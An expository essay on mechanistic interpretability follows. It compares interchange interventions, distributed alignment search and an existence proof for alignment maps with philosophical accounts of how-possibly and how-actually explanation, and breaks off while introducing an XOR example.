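# How-possibly and how-actually explanations of neural networks when the justifying interventions cannot be found

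## What it means to match a network to an algorithm

A how-possibly explanation describes how something could come about, and a how-actually explanation describes how it does. The distinction comes from the philosophy of science and has a new application in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe what goes on inside a trained neural network as an algorithm that a person can follow. Researchers usually support such a description by changing something inside the network and checking that the output changes as it would in the algorithm. A mathematical proof now shows that, for a wide range of networks and algorithms, some set of changes would pass this check, even when nobody knows which changes those are. What such a proof explains depends on what it means for a network to match an algorithm.

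An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer is a row of units ("neurons"), and each unit holds a number, its activation. To fill a layer, the network multiplies the previous layer's activations by a grid of weights, adds up the products for each unit, and then usually applies a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right. A researcher who has the weights can read and overwrite any activation on any input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers therefore already know, in a sense, every low-level causal fact about a network. But they don't know the principle behind its behaviour in terms that a person can grasp.

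### An algorithm written as a causal model

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, work through an example from psychology, the hierarchical equality task, which Premack introduced in 1983. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike. They are alike if the objects are the same within both pairs or different within both pairs. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons and most other animals psychologists have tested have failed, so the task serves as a test of abstract thought.

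There is an obvious way to solve it: compare the objects in the left pair, compare the objects in the right pair, then compare the two results. If each object is simply a 0 or a 1, three identical logic gates are enough. An XNOR gate takes two binary values and gives 1 if they are equal and 0 if they are not. Call the four objects A1, A2, A3 and A4. Then:

- B1 = XNOR(A1, A2), which is 1 if the left pair matches
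- B2 = XNOR(A3, A4), which is 1 if the right pair matches
- C = XNOR(B1, B2), the verdict, where 1 means "same" and 0 means "different"

On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the left pair differs and the right pair matches, so B1 is 0 and B2 is 1. These values differ, so the verdict C is 0, which means "different".

Written this way, the algorithm is a causal model, a set of variables each computed from others by a stated function. A causal model specifies what would happen if someone intervened on it. An intervention overrides the value of a variable and lets the rest of the system run. Suppose someone holds B2 at 0 on the same input. B2 no longer depends on A3 and A4, B1 is still 0, and the verdict becomes 1, "same".

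Interventions matter because different algorithms can give the same output for every input. A table listing the right verdict for each of the sixteen possible inputs would give the same answers as the three gates, but nothing in it corresponds to B2. An algorithm that compares only the left pair as a separate step and does everything else at once would also give the same answers. These three algorithms have different internal parts, so they differ in which interventions are possible and what those interventions do.

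### A network that matches by design

A neural network is also a causal model, with activations as its variables and weighted sums as its functions. Geiger, Harding and Icard built one by hand to fit the three-gate algorithm. It has thirteen variables: four inputs (x1 to x4), four units in each of the two hidden layers between input and output, and one output unit.

The first hidden layer takes differences. Its four units hold x1 − x2, x2 − x1, x3 − x4 and x4 − x3, with ReLU turning anything negative into zero. If the left pair matches, the two units on the left are both 0. If it does not, one of them is 1. The two units on the right do the same for the right pair. Write L for the sum of the two left units and R for the sum of the two right units, so that each is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a mismatched one. The second hidden layer then holds L − R and R − L (again with negatives turned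 into zero), followed by L and R themselves. The output unit weights these four numbers by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, adds them up and applies ReLU once more:

output = ReLU( |L − R| − 0.99 L − 0.99 R )

An output of zero means "same", and anything above zero means "different".

For the earlier input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first hidden layer is (1, 0, 0, 0), so L is 1 and R is 0. The second hidden layer is (1, 0, 1, 0). The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is above zero and so means "different", the correct answer.

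The article prints the last two weights as 0.99, without the minus signs. With those weights, two mismatched pairs would give an output of 1.98, which means "different", when the correct answer is "same". *Causal Abstraction* contains a larger network of the same design, and the formula there subtracts the last two terms. The terms are needed there because the objects are shapes, each encoded as a pair of arbitrary numbers. Two mismatched pairs can therefore be mismatched by unequal amounts, and |L − R| alone would then wrongly come out above zero. Subtracting nearly all of L and R fixes this, as long as neither amount is tiny compared with the other. With inputs of 0 and 1, the problem does not arise and the two terms are harmless.

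Matching the network to the algorithm means pairing units in the network with parts of the algorithm. Each input unit is paired with one object. The two left units of the first hidden layer are paired with B1, which counts as 1 when their activations are equal. The two right units are paired with B2 by the same rule, and the output unit is paired with C. The second hidden layer is not paired with anything in the algorithm. The pairing also discards some detail. The left units hold (1, 0) for the input pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the input pair (0, 1), but both count as B1 = 0 because the algorithm does not use information about which object is larger.

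### Swapping values between inputs

Researchers test the proposed pairing with interchange interventions, often called activation patching. They run the network on one input, the base, but set an internal variable to the value it takes on another input, the source. They do the same to the paired variable in the algorithm. If the pairing is right, the two outputs agree.

The base is still (1, 0, 1, 1), and the source is now (0, 0, 0, 1), which has a mismatched right pair. We run the network on the base, but overwrite the two right units of the first hidden layer with the values they have when the network runs on the source.

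| | Base (1, 0, 1, 1) | Source (0, 0, 0, 1) | Base, with right-hand units from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Second hidden layer | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| Weighted sum | 0.01 | 0.01 | −1.98 |
| Output after ReLU | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Network's verdict | different | different | same |
| Algorithm: B1, B2, C | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

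The network's verdict changes to "same", which is also the algorithm's output: B1 keeps its base value of 0, B2 takes its source value of 0, and the two are equal. The swap transferred the information that the right pair does not match, and the rest of the network combined this with the information it already had about the left pair. The swap cannot have worked by transferring the source's verdict, because neither input produces "same" on its own.

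One success could be luck, so the usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. With sixteen possible inputs, there are 256 combinations of base and source for B1 and another 256 for B2. The hand-built network gives the predicted output in all of them, so its IIA is 100%. This is because its output depends only on L and R, and each swap replaces one of these and leaves the other unchanged. When a task has two equally common answers, the baseline is about 50%, the IIA expected from blind guessing.

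IIA is a practical stand-in for a stricter relation, causal abstraction. Take any permitted intervention on the network. There are two ways to get from it to a state of the algorithm. One is to run the network with the intervention in place and then translate all its activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The other is to translate the intervention first, and then run the algorithm with the translated intervention in place. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if both routes always end in the same state. In symbols, with 𝓛 for the low-level system (the network), 𝓗 for the high-level one (the algorithm), τ for the translation of states and ω for the translation of interventions:

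τ( Run(𝓛 with i) ) = Run( 𝓗 with ω(i) ), for every permitted intervention i

This condition covers every variable in the algorithm, including the intermediate ones, whereas IIA compares only the final outputs. A researcher who signs as Erik points out, in a post comparing several such tests on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, that an IIA of 100% does not by itself establish causal abstraction. If a network and an algorithm both gave the same constant output for every input, any inner structure would get a perfect score. Few real cases are so extreme, but an algorithm can contain steps that never affect the output, and IIA would not detect them.

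### Why trained networks need an alignment map

In the hand-built network, each intermediate variable has its own units because the designers assigned them. Training, by contrast, tends to spread each piece of information over many units and to use each unit to represent several pieces. Neural network researchers described this pattern in the 1980s and called it distributed representation.

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on the hierarchical equality task, with objects encoded as random lists of numbers, until the networks solved it perfectly, even for objects that were not in the training data. The researchers then looked for B1 and B2 by testing one group of neurons after another. The best pairing in the first hidden layer had an IIA of 60%, barely better than guessing.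 On that evidence, the networks solved the task some other way.

The evidence was misleading, as a still smaller network in the same paper shows. This network computes "and", so it should give "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the two inputs, treated as a point in the plane and rotated by 20 degrees. The input (0, 1) gives the neurons the values −0.34 and 0.94, and (1, 1) gives them 0.60 and 1.28. The output is the sum of the two neurons minus 1.8, and a positive output means "true". With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the test swaps the first neuron's value. In the algorithm, replacing the first input by 1 gives "true". In the network, the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, or "false", so the test fails. The network does have the algorithm's structure, but along directions that don't line up with single neurons. Undoing the rotation before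 the swap gives coordinates that are simply the two inputs. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating again gives the neurons the values 0.60 and 1.28, so the output is 0.08, or "true", as in the algorithm.

A function that re-describes a layer in this way is an alignment map, in the terms of Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. It takes the activations of a layer and returns an equally long list of new coordinates, some of which the researcher pairs with the algorithm's variables. The coordinates left over go with no variable; on the account in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), they hold activity that makes no difference to the behaviour in question. The map must be invertible, so that no two states of the layer get the same description and every description leads back to one state. An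 interchange intervention then has three steps:

1. Apply the map to the layer's activations on the base input and on the source input.
2. In the base's coordinates, replace those that belong to the chosen variable with the source's.
3. Apply the inverse map, put the resulting activations back into the layer, and let the network run on.

Without step 2, the network would run as usual, because the inverse exactly undoes the map. But the map determines which interventions count as "setting B2", and with an elaborate map, such an intervention can change every neuron in the layer at once.

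Researchers choose how complex the map can be. Sutter and colleagues distinguish three families of maps. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, so using it amounts to the search among groups of neurons. Linear maps, typically rotations, turn the axes but keep them straight. Non-linear maps can bend the axes. Sutter and colleagues build these maps from a reversible neural network, which can be made more powerful by adding layers. Each family reflects a different assumption about how networks store information: in separate neurons, along straight directions, or in any way at all.

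### Learning the map by gradient descent

Nobody can guess the right rotation of a layer with sixteen or a thousand units, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which learns it. The researcher starts with a candidate algorithm and then looks for it in the network, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where". The researcher also chooses a layer and how many coordinates to give each variable. A computer then generates many combinations of base and source inputs and uses the algorithm to work out what the output should be after each swap. It starts with an arbitrary rotation, performs the swaps in the network, and measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones. Gradient descent, the same procedure that trains networks, adjusts the rotation to reduce the error. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed,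 so training changes only the map between them.

For the networks that had looked unpromising neuron by neuron, the search found a rotation of the first hidden layer with an IIA of 100%, using eight of sixteen coordinates for each of the two comparisons. Replacing this rotation with the nearest map that kept to single neurons lowered accuracy to 73%. Both results are the best of three runs, measured on the same data used to learn the rotation. Sutter and colleagues use fresh data in their later experiments, which is a harder test.

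When the map has to be a rotation, the search can fail, and this is much of the reason a high score counts as evidence. In the second and third hidden layers of the sixteen-unit networks, the best rotation for the same algorithm reached only 57% and 50%. A rival algorithm, which copies the first object and leaves all the comparing to the last step, stayed close to 50% in every layer, although in principle it solves the task just as well.

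The paper also reports running the search on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing and solved the task no better than chance. The search could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the sixteen-number input. The paper treats this as evidence that the search cannot create new behaviour from random structure. The evidence supports that conclusion for networks of modest size, but the result for very wide ones is a first sign that, given a wide enough hidden layer, the search can find a match in a network that has learned no algorithm.

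In the original distributed alignment search, the researcher has to try different numbers of coordinates for each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced boundless distributed alignment search, which learns that number along with the rotation, and applied it to the language model Alpaca.

Each of these experiments produces a map that other researchers can test by choosing new inputs, performing the swaps and checking whether the network's outputs still agree with the algorithm's. But the definition of causal abstraction requires only that a suitable map exist. The map need not be a rotation, or simple, or possible to find by any search. Sutter and colleagues proved that a suitable map always exists if any invertible map is allowed and a few further assumptions hold. What does someone know about a network if they know that such a map exists but cannot produce it?

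## Explaining how something could happen and how it does happen

Someone who knows that an alignment map exists but cannot produce it knows that something can be done, but not how. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether such knowledge explains anything. They began with historians' explanations and later turned to scientific models.

### Removing an apparent impossibility

The leading theory of explanation at the time was the covering law model. On this theory, an explanation consists of general laws and particular facts from which a description of the event follows. If a pipe bursts overnight, the explanation might be that the water in it froze, that water expands when it freezes, and that a full pipe of that strength cannot hold the extra volume. Someone who had known all this the evening before could have predicted the burst.

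Dray (1957), in *Explaining Why and Explaining How*, a chapter of his book *Laws and Explanation in History*, objected that many good explanations do not show that an event had to happen. His main example, taken from a magazine, was a radio broadcast of a baseball game in Victoria, British Columbia. The announcer described a long fly ball that was going to hit high up on the fence, then reported that the centre fielder had caught it. Listeners who knew that the fence was twenty feet high could not understand how he had reached the ball, but spectators could see that he had run up the ladder of the scorekeeper's platform at the back of the field.

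The listeners trusted the announcer but also knew that nobody can jump twenty feet. Hearing about the ladder satisfied them because it removed this conflict, although it did not show that the catch had to happen. A law about fielders would not have helped, since they already knew that fielders usually catch long fly balls. Nor would the fielder's motives, such as a threatened pay cut, since they had not asked why he tried so hard. Dray generalised from this example that "explaining how-possibly" rebuts the presumption that something could not have happened, and "explaining why-necessarily" rebuts the presumption that it need not have happened.

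He found the same pattern in history books. In 1640 the king's Privy Council decided to dissolve the Short Parliament, although the influential Earl of Strafford opposed the dissolution. One historian explains this by noting that Strafford arrived late at the meeting. His lateness removes the reason for thinking he would have stopped the others, but it does not explain why they wanted a dissolution.

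The missing fact is true in both cases. The fielder did use the ladder, and Strafford was late. Guessing that the fielder had bounced off a trampoline would also have removed the contradiction, but the guess would have been wrong. According to Verreault-Julien's *Understanding With Models*, Dray later stated explicitly that the condition that rebuts the presumption must really have held. A merely possible condition gives only a "possible explanation how-possibly". So the term did not originally mean a speculative explanation, and Dray did not contrast it with "how-actually". He treated "how did it come about?", which asks for the stages in order, as a separate question, and thought that a complete answer to it would be much like an answer to "why?".

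Dray expected critics to call his explanations incomplete, because having a ladder does not guarantee that a fielder will catch the ball. He admitted that it always makes sense to ask why something happened after hearing how it was possible. But he held that a how-possibly answer could still be complete for the question asked, and that "to demand a set of sufficient conditions would be to change the question".

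In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965), Hempel defended the covering law model. He accepted most of Dray's description of how-possibly explanation but denied that it was an objection to the model. He argued that how-possibly explanation belongs to the pragmatics of explanation, the part that depends on who is asking and what they already believe. He wanted his model to define scientific explanation independently of its audience, just as a definition of mathematical proof does not mention the people who read proofs.

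In Hempel's example, a teaspoon melts in a cup of hot punch, which puzzles someone who believes that metal does not melt at so low a temperature. It might be enough to reply that some metals do, such as Wood's alloy. This reply is weaker than Dray's ladder because it leaves open what the spoon was made of. For a full explanation, Hempel wanted someone to establish that it was one of the Wood's alloy spoons made for practical jokers. The melting would then follow from a law.

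The closest Hempel came to calling how-possibly explanations incomplete was in a footnote. The philosopher John Passmore had written that anyone who answers a how-possibly question without guessing is sketching an explanation of why the thing happened. Hempel called this "basically sound", adding only that the sketch might show that the event was probable rather than necessary. But the same footnote contains an example that counts against Passmore's claim. A man believes that spilling salt always brings bad luck within three days. He spills some, nothing happens, and he wonders how he could have escaped. The answer is that his belief was false. Hempel conceded that no explanation of why the man had to escape bad luck would be available.

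The salt example supports Dray's claim that a how-possibly question can have a complete answer that is not a fragment of some larger explanation. It also supports Hempel, because the answer is of no use to a person who never thought salt unlucky. An explanation of Dray's kind needs a presumption to remove. The failed search among groups of neurons had created a presumption that the networks that learned the hierarchical equality task did not contain the algorithm. Distributed alignment search then found a rotation that, like the ladder, removed the presumption and was something people could point to. It is less clear what presumption a proof that some map exists would remove, and the proof gives people no particular map to point to.

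### Conjectures about mechanisms

"How-possibly explanation" has since acquired another meaning. *Three conceptions of explaining how possibly* distinguishes Dray's kind, which shows that something is not ruled out by what people believed beforehand, from one that offers a potential explanation of how the thing comes about. Other potential explanations of the same thing usually follow. The trampoline would count as a how-possibly explanation in this newer sense.

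Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), gives definitions of this newer kind for models of mechanisms, which are parts whose organised activities produce some phenomenon. A how-possibly model is a loosely constrained conjecture about how parts might be organised to produce the phenomenon, and the modeller may have no idea whether the parts exist. A how-plausibly model is more or less consistent with what scientists know about the parts, what they can do and how they fit together. A how-actually model describes the real parts, activities and organisation that produce the phenomenon. Craver holds that only how-actually models explain, though how-possibly models help researchers map out the mechanisms worth considering. By his definitions, Dray's ladder belongs to a how-actually explanation, since the fielder climbed it.

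Craver illustrates the difference with multiplication. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply, because sliding one along the other adds logarithms, and adding logarithms multiplies the numbers. A model of human arithmetic based on this principle would give the right products, but most people do not multiply that way. A model can therefore get the outputs right and still be wrong about the mechanism. Craver calls models that do not propose a mechanism at all phenomenal models. One of his examples is a model of a rooster's daily rhythm, which reliably predicts the sunrise but does not explain it.

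How detailed a model is does not determine whether it is right, since a rough sketch of the real mechanism can be correct as far as it goes and a very detailed model can describe parts that do not exist. Craver places models on a scale from sketches to ideally complete descriptions. He warns about filler terms such as "encode" and "represent", which are both common in descriptions of neural networks. These terms are harmless as placeholders for later work, but they give only an illusion of understanding when people forget that they are placeholders.

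If detail and correctness are separate, a very simple model might give the actual explanation. Bokulich (2014) argues for a revision of this sort in *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes*. Tiger bush is vegetation that grows in regular bands across dry land, so it looks striped from the air. Scientists have simulated very similar stripes from highly idealised assumptions. Bokulich thinks philosophers have paid too little attention to the context of an explanation and to how abstractly it describes the thing to be explained. Verreault-Julien reports that she holds that some highly idealised models may come closer to a how-actually explanation than models with more concrete causal detail.

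A model can explain how one thing actually happens but only how another could happen. For example, a simple model might correctly identify what all dry places with banded vegetation have in common, and so explain why the bands form at all, but offer only a guess about why the bands on one particular plateau are forty metres wide. Researchers studying neural networks should therefore settle what needs explaining before asking whether an explanation is actual or merely possible, because explaining why a network answers correctly is different from explaining why it makes a particular mistake on a particular input.

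### What has to be possible

Verreault-Julien (2018), in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, puts the difference between the two kinds of explanation into a formula. A how-actually explanation is a claim of the form "p because q", where p is the thing to be explained and q is what explains it. A how-possibly explanation is a claim of the form

◇(p because q)

where the diamond means "possibly". The diamond covers the whole of "p because q", and several things follow from this.

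For "possibly, p because q" to be true, p and q must each be possible in the same sense of the word. Young-earth creationists attribute the Grand Canyon to Noah's flood. The flood could not have caused it, given how rock erodes, so "possibly, the canyon exists because of the flood" is false if "possibly" means causally possible. The sentence is still true if "possibly" means only logically possible, because it contains no contradiction.

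Even if p and q are each possible, it may not be possible that one explains the other. For example, roosters crow and the sun rises, but the crowing could not explain the sunrise.

Finally, p and q may both be known facts. The open question is then whether one holds because of the other. Verreault-Julien argues in *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain* (2023) that a very simple model can represent both facts accurately and still give only a how-possibly explanation. This is the case to watch for with neural networks. A researcher may know that a network solves a task and that some algorithm matches it under some map, without having shown that the network solves the task because it runs that algorithm.

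A how-possibly explanation also needs evidence, but evidence that something could happen may not support the claim that it did. Verreault-Julien's example is the economist Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model, which places two groups on a board and lets each piece move when too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. The board separates into blocks even if every piece would stay put in a mixed neighbourhood. This supports the claim that mild preferences could produce segregated cities, but it is not evidence that they did so in any particular city. Someone could accept the claim while knowing that the cause in a given city was something else, such as discrimination by landlords.

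The philosopher of biology Patrick Forber further distinguished global from local how-possibly explanations in 2010, and Verreault-Julien includes this distinction in his comparison. A global explanation is relative to general theory. For example, a mathematical model might show that natural selection can preserve a trait that harms its bearer, as long as relatives benefit enough. The explanation need not concern any actual species, and Forber requires only that it be consistent with the formal constraints. A local explanation concerns a particular case, such as why the workers of one species of ant do not breed. The trait and the generalisations about selection are real, but the starting conditions are speculative. Forber calls such accounts "just-so stories" and sees no harm in them as long as people recognise them as such.

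| Account | What the explanation claims | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Dray | The event was possible, because a certain condition held | The condition really held |
| Hempel, as Verreault-Julien reads him | The event happened because of certain laws and facts | The logical form of an explanation |
| Forber, global | Possibly, events of some kind happen because of certain causes | Consistency with general theory |
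| Forber, local | Possibly, this event happened because of certain starting conditions | A real event and real generalisations; the starting conditions may be speculative |
| Verreault-Julien | Possibly, the event happened because of certain causes | Event and causes that are possible in the same sense; neither need be actual |

A theorem about a broad class of networks gives a global result. It applies to a particular trained network if that network meets the theorem's conditions, which someone has to check.

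"Possible" can also mean either epistemically or objectively possible. Something is epistemically possible if nothing we know rules it out. It is objectively possible if it is compatible with how the world works, or with mathematics, regardless of what anyone knows. In 1644 Marin Mersenne listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 as a prime number. It was epistemically possible that he was right until Édouard Lucas proved in 1876 that the number is not prime, but it was never objectively possible. Something can also be objectively possible but not epistemically possible, as when the centre fielder could have dropped the ball but we know that he did not.

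Epistemic possibility is often easy to establish, because the less anyone knows about the inside of a system, the more accounts of it remain epistemically possible. Objective possibility takes more work to show, and later discoveries about what actually happened do not overturn it. Disagreements can depend on which kind of possibility a person has in mind. For instance, the economist Robert Sugden insists that Schelling's model does more than establish a logical possibility, because it describes a way the world could be. Verreault-Julien takes this to be a claim about epistemic or causal possibility. Work on the topic continues, and a recent collection, *Modeling the Possible*, devotes one of its three parts to kinds of possibility.

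Showing that something is possible may also fall short of explaining how it is possible. *How to Explain How-Possibly* makes capturing this distinction the main test of any theory of how-possibly explanation. In its account, a how-possibly explanation must be a potential explanation of why the thing is so, and must also relieve an "imaginative frustration" by enabling its recipient to imagine how the thing could come about. The second condition makes explanation depend on the audience, which Hempel would have rejected, but the distinction can be drawn without that condition. For example, a mathematician can prove that an equation has a solution by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that it has none. Readers then know that a solution exists, but may have no idea what it looks like or how to find one.

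### Three questions, and the nerve impulse

These accounts disagree about what deserves the name of explanation. Together, though, they supply three questions to ask about any how-possibly claim:

1. What did people think was impossible, and why?
2. In what sense does the account show it to be possible?
3. What evidence would bring the account closer to being the actual explanation?

Craver's main case, the nerve impulse, shows how the answers can differ. A nerve cell at rest has a voltage of about −60 to −70 millivolts across its membrane. During an impulse, the voltage shoots up to about +35 millivolts and falls back again, because the membrane briefly lets electrically charged sodium and potassium atoms (ions) through. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an equation for the current across the membrane of a giant nerve fibre in the squid:

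I = C_M dV/dt + G_K n⁴ (V − V_K) + G_Na m³h (V − V_Na) + G_l (V − V_l)

The total current I is the sum of the current from charge building up on the membrane, the potassium current, the sodium current, and a small leak of other ions. In each of the last three terms, G is the maximum conductance for those ions, and the bracket measures how strongly the voltage drives them. The variables n, m and h, which lie between 0 and 1 and change with voltage and time, determine how much of the maximum conductance is available at any moment.

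In the physical picture Hodgkin and Huxley had in mind for m³h, sodium can pass only when three "activation" particles have moved from the outside of the membrane to sites on the inside and no "inactivation" particle is blocking the way. If m is the probability that any one activation particle has moved, and h is the probability that nothing is blocking, then m³h is the probability that sodium can get through. When m is 0.5 and h is 0.8, m³h is 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1, so the membrane conducts sodium at a tenth of its maximum rate. The equation accounted for the shape of the impulse, its speed along the fibre, the short period afterwards when the cell is harder to excite, and several other measurements.

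Nobody doubted that nerve impulses occur, but it was unclear what arrangement could produce the curves Hodgkin and Huxley had measured. They had earlier supposed that carrier molecules moved the ions across the membrane, and they could not make that idea fit their measurements. Gating particles were an arrangement that could produce the curves. The problem was more a gap in knowledge than a contradiction like the one that puzzled Dray's radio listeners, so the particles are closer to Craver's conjectures than to Dray's ladder.

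The possibility was mainly epistemic, because nothing known in 1952 ruled the particles out or showed that a squid's membrane contained them. In Forber's terms the account was local. The impulse and the laws of electricity and chemistry used in the equation were real, but the particles were a guess.

Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism". They thought equations of a very different form could have described the data equally well. For example, they could have used one variable for sodium, but they chose two because that made the curves easier to fit. A different choice would have suggested different particles, or none. They could use a voltage clamp to hold the membrane at any voltage they liked and record the current, and their equations predicted the results of such interventions well. They could also replace the sodium outside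 the fibre, which let them separate the sodium current from the potassium current. But they could not move a single gating particle to see whether sodium then got through.

Evidence about the parts settled the matter. In the 1960s Clay Armstrong and Bertil Hille committed themselves to specific assumptions: that ions pass through water-filled pores, that these pores are proteins, that sodium and potassium have different ones, that the pores have gates that open and close, and that certain molecules can plug them. Prominent biophysicists thought this premature. At the annual meetings of the Biophysical Society, some asked speakers who used the word "channel" to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications. But researchers could test each assumption and gradually rule out rival mechanisms. The poison tetrodotoxin, for example, prevents impulses by blocking the sodium channels. Biochemists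 eventually isolated the channel proteins and worked out their amino acid sequences. The membrane's conductance changes because these proteins change shape.

The gating particles were therefore a useful how-possibly account, but not the actual one. In 1952, "Possibly, the conductance changes because particles move" was true in the epistemic sense, even though the claim was false without "possibly". It helped Hodgkin and Huxley construct an equation that won them a Nobel Prize. Craver notes that parts of the equation correspond to features of the real channels, but he considers the fit imperfect and a matter of luck.

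Hodgkin and Huxley did know that the membrane's permeability changes during an impulse and that the resulting flow of ions makes up the current, and Craver accepts this as a partial explanation. Whether they could explain how something actually happens or only how it could happen therefore depends on the question, as Bokulich's argument would lead one to expect. They could partly explain what actually carries the current in a nerve impulse, but they could say only what might open the membrane to sodium.

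## What the existence proof shows, step by step

Sutter and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, for any neural network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task, some alignment map makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. The theorem doesn't involve a guess about parts, which Hodgkin and Huxley's gating particles were.

The theorem that Sutter and colleagues prove is narrower than the claim in their abstract that "any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm". First, the algorithm has to give the same output as the network on every input when nobody intervenes, so a sorting algorithm does not match a network that plays chess. Second, the match covers only interventions that set variables to values they can take when someone runs the system on real inputs. These include ordinary interchange interventions, swaps of several variables at once from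 different sources, and swaps from a source run that already contains a swap. Researchers rarely test anything else in practice, so this second limit does little to weaken the theorem.

### The five assumptions

The inputs must be countable, meaning that someone could list them as first, second, third and so on, even if the list never ended. Digital images are countable, and so are prompts for a language model, because each prompt is a finite string of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary. Arbitrary real numbers are not countable, and Sutter and colleagues concede that the assumption does not hold for every network. Formally, it does not hold for their main test case, a version of the hierarchical equality task in which each object consists of four real numbers between −0.5 and 0.5.

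The second assumption is that no layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations. The hand-built network for hierarchical equality violates this. Whenever both pairs match, its first hidden layer is (0, 0, 0, 0), whether the objects were zeros or ones. Suppose we try to align this network with the algorithm that copies the first object and does all the comparing later. With (0, 0, 0, 0) as the base and (1, 1, 1, 1) as the source, the source's first object replaces the base's, so the algorithm compares the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 0) and outputs "different". But the two inputs produce identical activations in both hidden layers, so a swap changes nothing under any map, and the network still outputs "same". The theorem's conclusion is therefore false for this network and this algorithm.

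Trained networks seem better at keeping inputs distinct. Sutter and colleagues ran 1.28 million random inputs through small networks trained on hierarchical equality, repeated this ten times, and never found two inputs with the same activations. However, the networks had nearly erased the differences that did not matter for the task. In the third layer, the nearest inputs that agreed on both comparisons were about 0.0003 apart, while the nearest inputs that disagreed on at least one were about 0.015 apart.

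Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, almost surely loses no information when its weights are random. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that training does not change this. Two given prompts can produce the same activations only if the weights fall in a set with zero volume, just as a curve on a plane has zero area. Random starting weights miss such a set with probability one, and a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the distribution of possible weights but cannot collapse it onto the set. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about five billion pairs of prompts in several language models and found no collisions. Their proof requires smooth functions, which excludes ReLU, and anyone can still create a collision deliberately, for example by giving two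 tokens the same starting activations.

Third, every output must be reachable from every layer. For each possible output, some activations of the layer must give that output the highest score without a tie, even if no input ever produces those activations. Suppose a layer has a single unit with activation h, and the network scores three possible answers as h, −h and 0 and picks the highest. The third answer ties when h is 0 and loses otherwise, so it is unreachable. Something similar can happen in a language model, which chooses among far more tokens than its last layer has units. Sutter and colleagues cite work suggesting that this is rare in practice.

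Fourth, the network must have room for the algorithm. Each variable needs its own coordinate, a variable that depends on another must sit in a later layer, and every layer must have at least one coordinate to spare. An algorithm with fifty successive steps does not fit into a network with three hidden layers. Sutter and colleagues expect most reasonable algorithms to fit into today's large networks.

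Finally, the network must solve the task, but the task can be whatever the network does. If a network that adds numbers gets three sums wrong, an algorithm that makes the same three mistakes satisfies the assumption. The assumption rules out only algorithms whose outputs differ from the network's before anyone intervenes.

### Constructing the map

The proof works through the network one layer at a time. If a layer holds none of the algorithm's variables, the map leaves its activations as they are. If it does hold some, the construction has four steps:

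1. List the natural states, which are the sets of activations the layer can have before anyone intervenes on it. Give each natural state new coordinates in such a way that every single coordinate tells all the states apart. The simplest way is to number the states and write the number in every coordinate, so that state 7 in a layer of two units becomes (7, 7).
2. Form every combination of coordinates that swaps can produce. If someone replaces the first coordinate of state 7 with that of state 3, the result is (3, 7). This is a recombined state, and the network never produces it by itself.
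3. For each recombined state, run the algorithm with the corresponding swap and note its output. Then choose activations that make the network give this output, that are not a natural state, and that no other recombined state has taken. The inverse of the map sends the recombined state to these activations.
4. Pair off the remaining activations with the remaining coordinates, so that the map is invertible.

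The first step is possible because there are more real numbers than states in any list, even an infinite one. This step also makes each coordinate encode the whole input. If a coordinate holds the number 7, for example, we can find the value of the algorithm's variable by looking up which input has that number and running the algorithm on it. This works with any coordinate, not just the one matched to the variable. The spare coordinate keeps the base input's number even when a swap overwrites all the others, so the coordinates together always contain enough information to work out what the algorithm would do.

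The third step needs a large supply of unused activations. The reachability assumption provides at least one state of the layer that yields the desired output. Because that output scores strictly higher than any other and the network is continuous, every state in a small enough ball around the first one also yields it. The ball contains uncountably many states, but only countably many states are natural or recombined, so there are always unused ones left.

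Both steps treat activations as real numbers with unlimited precision. Computers often store an activation in 16 bits, which allow at most 65,536 different values. Nikolaou and colleagues count more than 34 billion pairs of one-token prompts for the language model Gemma 3-1B, which implies a vocabulary of about 260,000 tokens. A single 16-bit coordinate therefore has too few values to distinguish even all the one-token prompts. On a real machine, each variable would need several coordinates, and the construction would work only as long as the machine had enough different states to give each prompt its own.

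If the algorithm has variables in several layers, the later layers must also keep the recombined states apart. Tests for collisions between ordinary prompts do not check this, because ordinary prompts never produce recombined states.

### One network, two algorithms

The construction is easiest to see in a small example, XOR ("exclusive or"). XOR takes two bits and returns 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. There are only four possible inputs.

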